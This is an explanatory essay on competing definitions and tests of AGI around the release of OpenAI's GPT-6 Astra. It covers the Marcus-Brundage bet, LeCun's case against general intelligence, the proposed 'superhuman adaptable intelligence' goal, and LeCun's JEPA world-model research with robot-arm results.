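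The interviewer, Ben Thompson, suggested that real AGI might need to keep learning after training. Brockman considered the choice between storing memories in a model's weights and writing them to a file a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. He added that the simple method of writing notes had worked far better than people expected two years earlier. His answer puts him among those who count saved notes as memory, a position others dispute.

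OpenAI's own announcements were more cautious. Its launch page lists test results and makes no claim about AGI. An unsigned news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a vague term that might be just a marketing phrase.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Crusoe's head had called the data centre's home town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had supplied more than 100,000 chips for the site and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

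Huang had made a similar claim in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI able to create a billion-dollar company. TechSpot reports that he thought an AI could run such a company, though not Nvidia, and that in August he told investors the AGI milestone was senseless. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar test. Gil Luria, an analyst interviewed by Roytburg, thought Astra could build such a company in theory but called it "a hypothetical" until somebody, or an agent alone, had done it. One success would also be weak evidence, because if a million agents each started a business, one might make a fortune by luck.

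Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, and so did OpenAI. An incentive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make a claim false, as The Next Web acknowledges. The larger weakness is that, as the AGI Society's September 10 report points out, neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The two statements are compatible, because someone who believed that AGI had arrived would have more reason for caution. The Next Web, however, presents them as opposite readings of the same model.

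Others agreed with Huang only by using a weak definition of AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes four stages of AGI, starting with "competent" AGI. A system at that stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and notices gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them. Such a system is neither general nor highly autonomous, which makes it almost the opposite of what the charter defines as AGI.

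The AGI Society reviewed the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. It found evidence from Astra itself in several areas, including ARC-AGI-3, mathematics and computer use. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had evaluated Astra on other proposed components of general intelligence. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers only a very specific part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

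The society also distinguishes what Astra can do alone from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of the claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A more capable internal model had found the solution, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check, so the discovery doesn't show that Astra is AGI. But the charter's definition refers to "systems", in the plural, so OpenAI could count both models.

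Investors mainly traded on OpenAI's prospects. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, while Nvidia fell 2%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal of AGI because they reflect too many other things, such as how much competition will cut AI companies' profits. He prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. These rise when people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save, and when companies expect rapid growth, because they want to borrow more. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates.

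Higher rates can also lower share prices, because they make future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $82 at a rate of 2% and $39 at 10%. So the arrival of AGI could, in principle, make Nvidia's shares fall.

Halperin would expect real interest rates near 10% if investors expected the 10% growth that some AI executives talk about. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites a finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors were disappointed.

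This is evidence about what investors expect AI to do to the economy. It would count against a claim that Astra was about to transform the economy, but much less against a claim that Astra could do most jobs if employers reorganised their work around it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment and social transformation. The charter's definition appears to be about capability, while bond prices depend on all three.

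### The Marcus-Brundage test

Marcus answered Huang with a test from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI.

One might expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert's ability: writing a persuasive legal brief with no made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The other four, which would stretch the most able people, are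 writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify.

The rules give developers a fair amount of leeway. They may adapt a system to each task, as long as they don't use ten completely separate systems. For each task they may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges accepted by both men will decide the outcome, and may take months to do so. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in hardware is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

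If AI succeeds at eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Because Brundage is risking ten times as much as Marcus, he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

The threshold is so high that no single person could be expected to pass. A system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the four exceptional ones. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" concrete, but the bet is ten months older than their definition, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

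Marcus can make only limited use of the test against Huang, because he and Brundage agreed that passing it would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but not that failing it would show its absence. People who fail it are still considered generally intelligent. Failing the four ordinary tasks would be much better evidence against a claim of AGI than failing to win an Oscar.

Marcus has judged that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. The judges have not ruled. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, which the two men later made easier. A system would now have to convert 20 papers out of 20, and the papers could rely only on mathematics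 that is in existing computer libraries or close to what they contain.

### Earlier claims that AGI had arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in October 2023, before Brockman and Huang made their claims, that the leading language models of the day were already AGI. The models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the conversation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but was the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later machines surpassed it completely.

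In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published a similar argument by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. They wrote that people credit one another with general intelligence without requiring perfection, expertise in every field or superhuman ability, and that a machine need not think like a person. They argued that language models that hold human-like conversations, win medals at mathematical olympiads and help with research meet the same standard.

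Chen and colleagues also answered several objections. They argued that models don't need bodies to be intelligent, since someone who communicates only through text can obviously be intelligent. They accepted that models mostly wait for questions and don't set their own goals, but thought this was a matter of autonomy, not intelligence. They also accepted that models need far more data than a child does, but argued that how a system acquired an ability doesn't settle whether it has that ability.

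The last two replies conflict directly with other definitions. The charter requires autonomy, and Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning. In Musser's article, Bach agrees with Chollet on this point, while Goertzel, who had used Astra, complains instead that it lacked a creative spark.

It is fair to compare models with ordinary people, and doing so shows that hardly any human could meet some proposed requirements, such as some of the Marcus-Brundage tasks. But passing human tests is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. GPT-5, released six months before the *Nature* article, scored zero for storing new long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment.

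If AGI arrived in 2023 in a crude form, as the ENIAC comparison suggests, it came without the effects that companies and forecasters usually attach to the term. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do most economically valuable work, which the models of 2023 could not do. Anyone who accepts the earlier date needs another word for the systems that investors, governments and workers are waiting for.

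### Astra under each definition

The table sets Astra against the main definitions and tests of AGI. "Not tested" means that no result for Astra itself supports a verdict.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Judges cannot tell it from a person | Not tested; earlier GPT models provide evidence |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | A high score across all computable environments | Not tested; nobody can compute the exact score, and the measure has no AGI threshold |
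| ARC Prize's definition | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Met on ARC-AGI-3 games with reasoning preserved; not tested on skills in general |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not tested as a whole; no agreed task list |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | 100% across ten areas | Not tested |
| Hassabis's Einstein test | Discovering relativity from earlier physics | Not tested; Astra's training included modern physics |
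| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown; tests cover only computer work and lack a human comparison |
| OpenAI's shorter definition | Being generally smarter than humans | Brockman thinks so; no agreed test |
| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs people do for pay | Not tested across jobs |
| Goertzel's coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Not tested |
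| Huang's test of March 2026 | Creating a billion-dollar company | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage's test | Eight of ten tasks | No ruling; Marcus reportedly counts one or two |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard | Broad competence through language | Met, as it was by models in 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues' standard | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Met, if earlier models already met it |

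## LeCun's argument that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun denies that people are generally intelligent, which most definitions of AGI assume even though they disagree about what a machine must do to qualify. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and now works at his own company, AMI Labs. In a lecture, he said of AGI, "I hate that term," and gave as his reason that people are "highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors used this objection to argue for a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues).

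### Why people seem general to themselves

The argument starts from natural selection, which fitted people for survival in the physical world. People therefore find the tasks their ancestors needed to do easy, however complex those tasks are. Almost everyone can walk across a cluttered room, but hardly anyone plays chess well. Computers have the opposite pattern, which AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

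LeCun gives a more exact illustration in *Yann LeCun*, an interview clip from the AI Podcast. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut the fibres from one eye and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun thinks even an infant would never learn to see as well as other people do. Neighbouring points in a scene would now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. This wiring suits input in which nearby signals are related, and the brain cannot rewire itself when they aren't.

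He then counts the possible tasks. If each fibre is either on or off, a pattern-recognition task is a rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of signals. Two fibres have four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules. Five fibres have 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion rules, and ten fibres have more rules than the observable universe has atoms. A million fibres have $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ rules, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

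LeCun says people do not notice what they are missing because they can't imagine tasks outside their own comprehension. He compares this to how physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and use the word "heat" for the energy of all the motion they can't track. That motion may have a strong structure that people are not equipped to perceive.

People can see their limits in chess because machines now play better than they do. A player has to search a tree of possible moves, but human memory can hold very little of it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer especially hard. LeCun concludes that "general" and "human-level" conflict, because people use AGI to mean intelligence like their own,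 which is specialised.

The chess example does not show this, because people can lose to a machine at chess and still have a very broad range of skills. The point about blind spots is also weaker than it looks, since a being with no blind spots would feel just as general as people do. Tasks that people measurably fail at are better evidence. Chollet made the same case using one such task, finding the longest route through a set of points.

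The count of possible rules sets too strict a test of generality. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$ different settings, so it can cover practically none of the $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ rules, and the same will be true of any machine ever built. By this standard, a person and a worm are about equally specialised. Nearly all of the rules are also arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn. LeCun may be right that some rules have patterns people would miss, but the number of possible rules is not evidence of that.

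The scrambled nerve is the best of the examples, though it can also support the opposing view. A second person with a recording of the scrambled signals and a computer could work out the original order by checking which fibres tend to be active together, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. Human reasoning can thus solve a problem that human vision can't. Whether people are specialised therefore depends on whether "human intelligence" means the brain's built-in circuits or everything people can achieve by thinking and making tools.

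### The exchange with Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to do well in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

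Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk backed him, saying "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

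LeCun and his co-authors answered in their February paper that they had not confused the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that a brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, a real person has finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

This is a good answer to the point about Turing machines. With enough time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. People differ from that computer in how much they learn in the time they have.

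LeCun's argument is a much weaker answer to the point that people invented chess. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives similar examples. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but people have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed. Their ancestors did neither, and never had to build anything much more complicated than a spear. The page grants that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, but it treats generality as a matter of degree. In its examples, Deep Blue could play only chess, the methods behind AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari video games, and people can learn vastly more than either.

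One might object that no individual built a submarine alone. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay closer to LeCun's side, says that people with computers, or in organisations, come nearer to general intelligence than individuals do, though they have blind spots too. It also points out that g, the psychologists' general factor, shows only that people's abilities are correlated. A person with a high g could still be hopeless at tasks that no IQ test includes.

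LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about existing AI systems. At the World Economic Forum in Davos a month later, both said in separate remarks that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has since come to expect AGI within three years. LeCun still said in November that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

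### Three criteria and seven definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by the ability to do important human work. SAI is defined by the ability to learn anything important, including tasks people can't do.

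They then set three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning the goal is possible in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to describe something truly general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that seven definitions fail, and they name only one failure for each, even where they see several.

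| Definition | Credited to | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult's cognitive versatility and proficiency | Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues | Inconsistent | Covers only work with economic value |
| Doing pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Hassabis | Inconsistent | Limited to humans and to cognitive tasks |
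| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Chollet | Inconsistent | Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Broad generality with human-level performance or better | Morris and colleagues | Infeasible | Finite resources cannot produce such direct performance |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Infeasible | The range includes every computable environment |
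| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |

The second and last rows are the same sentence from OpenAI's charter, so the paper has rejected six definitions, not seven. Morris and colleagues had only discussed that sentence as one of nine earlier formulations. The two verdicts on it do not contradict each other, because one definition can have two faults.

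Every definition of AGI would fail one of the first two criteria, because a definition that covers every computable task is infeasible, and one that covers fewer is inconsistent because it isn't truly general. But in ordinary English "general" seldom means "universal", and nobody expects a general store to stock everything. *Response to Blake Richards*, an essay answering a neuroscientist who had made an argument like LeCun's, says that the G in AGI should be understood as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", not as in a general proof of a theorem. Calling the goal "human-level AI" would remove the supposed inconsistency without changing any requirement. LeCun has no objection to that phrase and believes machines can reach human-level intelligence.

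Goldfeder and colleagues expected critics to call this a quarrel about semantics. They reply that semantics matter a great deal when the word names the goal of a field. They argue that researchers who believe people are general will aim to imitate people, which is too small an ambition. This objection is better than the one about consistency, and it does not depend on whether people are general. Hendrycks and colleagues give no extra credit for superhuman performance, so a machine could make discoveries that no person ever would without raising its score.

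### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

The paper's case against universal definitions relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than every other on all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997.

Suppose a program has seen the sun rise on three mornings and has to predict whether it will rise on each of the next two. There are four possible outcomes. The table gives the share of correct predictions for three programs.

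| What happens | Predicts two sunrises | Predicts none | Predicts one, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunrise, sunrise | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Sunrise, none | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| None, sunrise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| None, none | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Every possible program averages 50%, because whatever it predicts for a morning is wrong in exactly half of the outcomes. More data would not change this average, because even after a million sunrises, the next two mornings would have the same four possible outcomes.

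The result depends on counting all four outcomes equally. In the real world the sun keeps rising, and the first program is right. The theorem does establish that a learner needs assumptions about the world, as Goldfeder and colleagues say. But some assumptions, such as that patterns tend to persist, hold for an enormous range of tasks. A system that starts with them can be good at protein chemistry, law and cookery, and do badly only in worlds where experience is no guide to anything, which an AGI would not need to handle. The theorem also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives more weight to simpler environments. A system can score well on that measure without reaching AIXI's incomputable maximum.

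Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets practically none. This assumes that every task needs its own share. But a child who learns to add in columns can do infinitely many sums without studying each one. How much tasks have in common depends on the world, so it cannot be determined from a theorem that treats all possible worlds alike.

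If the argument worked, it would also count against SAI, which has to learn an unlimited number of tasks. The paper avoids this problem by limiting SAI to human tasks and other useful ones. Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and OpenAI all limit their definitions in a similar way, and the paper calls those definitions inconsistent for that reason.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence as a target

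Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and it need not have all those skills at once. The definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call the result general and reject human performance as the benchmark. They expect world models and self-supervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) to help, but do not require any particular design.

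This is a very demanding standard for a proposal that embraces specialisation. Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An SAI must be able to surpass people at every task, apparently including physical ones, and also learn to do things that no one can do. Engineers could copy such a system and train each copy for a different job, and together the copies would outperform people at everything. Most people would call that AGI, and many would call it superintelligence.

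The measure is also less clear than the paper suggests, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined. They say that the choice between, for instance, economic value and social agreement hardly affects their argument, but it does affect the score. Suppose system A takes 2 weeks to surpass people at designing proteins and 30 weeks at folding laundry, while system B takes 20 weeks and 3 weeks. If both tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of 11.5 weeks against A's 16. If protein design counts three times as much as folding laundry, A is faster, with an average of 9 weeks against B's 15.75.

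The definition of SAI also doesn't say how to measure speed. A system could learn in fewer hours because it has more computers, or in fewer attempts because it learns more from each one. Chollet's formula counts experience and prior knowledge, and ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, but the definition of SAI specifies no unit. It also sets no time limit, so a system that needed a century to surpass people at a task might still qualify. The paper criticizes OpenAI's definition because the number of tasks to test keeps growing, but testing for SAI would also require a steady supply of new tasks, since a system can learn each one for the first time only once.

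### Specialists and generalists in practice

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, in practice, specialised systems outperform general ones. They say it is highly unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will beat a specialist at either. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained only to predict protein shapes, and which set a new standard of accuracy. They also cite negative transfer, which occurs when a network learns several tasks together and a change to the shared weights that helps with one task makes the network worse at another. They acknowledge that learning tasks together can also improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure.

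More recent evidence on the same side comes from OpenAI. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* that the company's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, outscored its general model, GPT-5.5, on a test called LifeSciBench.

General-purpose models have produced strong evidence against LeCun's argument, especially in mathematics. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was a general-purpose model, not one built for the equations of fluid flow. But mathematics is unusually well suited to the way these models are trained, because a computer can check a proof, so success there is weaker evidence about tasks with no clear right answer.

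Proteins are a more direct test because they are the paper's own example. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. For the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for a single target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

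凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. OpenAI's models did better against specialised programs in computer tests.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Binding in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, separate experiment) |
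| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting small molecules to proteins | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the second task, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage notes that some of the computer results may also reflect memorised data. The models were also weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for, so the specialist is still ahead on the paper's own example. But a general model has matched or beaten specialists at several neighbouring tasks, which would be unexpected if the argument from limited resources were right.

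One reason may be that the argument compares systems with equal resources. A general model can have a far larger budget than a specialist because many kinds of customers pay for it, and some of what it learns elsewhere, such as how to write code, is useful for work on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a generalist could match a specialist by developing specialised parts internally. Such models may well work that way, but this allowance makes the claim hard to test, since it could explain any general model's success.

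*Response to Blake Richards* offers an answer to the whole argument that fits the laboratory experiment, in which a general model worked alongside specialised ones. A truly general AI that was asked to fold proteins and didn't know how would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold did not exist, the AI would read the textbooks and set about inventing it. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but working out what kind of system would do each job, and then building it, takes many of the same skills. A general system would therefore be valuable for choosing and making specialised tools, even if those tools remained the best at every task.

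LeCun's evidence against today's AI is mostly about the physical world. He said on the December podcast that robots still can't do what any cat can, and he told his audience in 2024 that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car could yet drive itself everywhere. This is a serious reply to people who say that AGI has arrived because language models can discuss almost anything. But although LeCun denies that people are general, he still faults machines for having a narrower range of abilities than people and even cats have.

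## Advanced machine intelligence as a research programme

Advanced machine intelligence (AMI) is LeCun's name for what he wants to build instead of AGI. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with the Google executive James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he uses the term for the kind of intelligence that animals and people have, which need not reach human level. His lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), list four requirements. The system must learn world models from sensory input, for instance by learning everyday physics from video, have a lasting memory, and plan its actions to meet an objective. It must also be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", the extra training that companies use to improve a language model's behaviour.

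Morris and colleagues thought a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it works. LeCun's list mostly describes how the system works, so researchers can use it to decide what to build, but it doesn't include a test of whether they have succeeded.

Part of the case for learning from the senses is about quantity. LeCun reckons that a large language model of early 2024 had trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and some 2 million nerve fibres from its eyes each carry about 10 bytes a second:

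$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That is more than 50 times as much as the language model's text. The comparison overstates the importance of vision, because neighbouring fibres carry nearly the same signal, and children who are blind from birth also come to understand the physical world. But it does explain LeCun's claim that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours, since the lessons come after years of watching things move. His programme follows the same order, with long training on unlabelled video and then a little practice at the task.

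### An agent that searches for low-cost actions

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) introduced the design, which has six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the others for each task.

To act, the system first uses perception to estimate the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state that each action would lead to. The cost module scores the predicted states, and a high score means something like discomfort. The actor then revises the sequence until it finds one with a low predicted cost. The system carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

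According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost and adjust the action accordingly. A Temple University summary of the paper divides the cost module into a hard-wired part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic. Planning takes time, so LeCun's colloquium slides (2022) also describe a reactive mode that goes straight from perception to action.

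Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a desk with a laptop on it. The task cost is the predicted distance between the cup and its destination. A guardrail, a cost term for safety, adds 10 to any plan that would take the cup over the laptop.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, over the laptop | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Around the laptop, stopping a little short | 1 | 0 | 1 |
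| Stay put | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robot goes around. LeCun objects that a pure language model makes no such comparison and instead produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

Longer tasks need several levels of planning. In LeCun's example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Higher levels predict further ahead and leave out details, such as traffic lights, that can't all be predicted in advance. In 2024 LeCun's group was still trying to train a system to do this on toy problems.

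### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A planner of this kind depends on its world model, and LeCun's main technical proposal is a way to train that model. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Much of the detail in a frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is also unpredictable.

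LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of a scene rather than its pixels. He compares it to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume and ignores individual molecules. The right description can make a hard prediction easy. For example, planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which was hard to explain until astronomers treated the Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun.

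For video, the training software hides patches of a clip. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called a representation. A slowly changing copy of the encoder does the same for the whole clip. A predictor network then guesses the copy's numbers for the hidden patches, and training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to shrink the error:

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x), \Delta) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert$$

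Here $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $\Delta$ marks where they were, and $y$ is the full clip. $E$ is the encoder, $\bar{E}$ is its slow copy, and $P$ is the predictor. The error does not involve pixels, so the encoder can drop details that are unpredictable from the clip.

If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, prediction would be perfect, but the numbers would carry no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse. The slow copy helps prevent it because training never adjusts the copy directly to make prediction easier. Other versions of JEPA train the encoder to keep as much information as possible.

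The models that researchers have built so far lack an important part of LeCun's design, a variable that stands for what the system cannot know, such as whether a car at a junction will turn left or right. This variable lets the world model represent both futures and the planner prepare for the worse one. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic model, points out that the main video models instead learn to make a single prediction.

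### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

The first video model of this type, V-JEPA, appeared in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). Its successor is the best test of the programme so far. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor takes an action and predicts the encoder's representation of the next camera view. The robot videos had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

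The team tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. A person gives the system a photograph of the desired result. Before each movement, it predicts the outcomes of 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, then picks the action whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. The team compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate human demonstrations, and Cosmos, which predicts by generating video. The results below come from the one laboratory that tested all three, with ten trials per task.

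| | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Planning time per action | – | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The comparison with Cosmos supports LeCun's claim about pixels, since Cosmos did worse despite training on 20 million hours of video. But the test conditions were uneven. As far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, and because it is so slow, they let it test only a tenth as many candidates per round. There were also only ten trials, so the gap between 0% and 20% is two grasps.

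The system also falls far short of the ability of LeCun's ten-year-old to clear the dinner table. For each pick-and-place task, a person had to supply three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The person was doing the higher level of planning. At 16 seconds per action, the 18 steps took nearly five minutes. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

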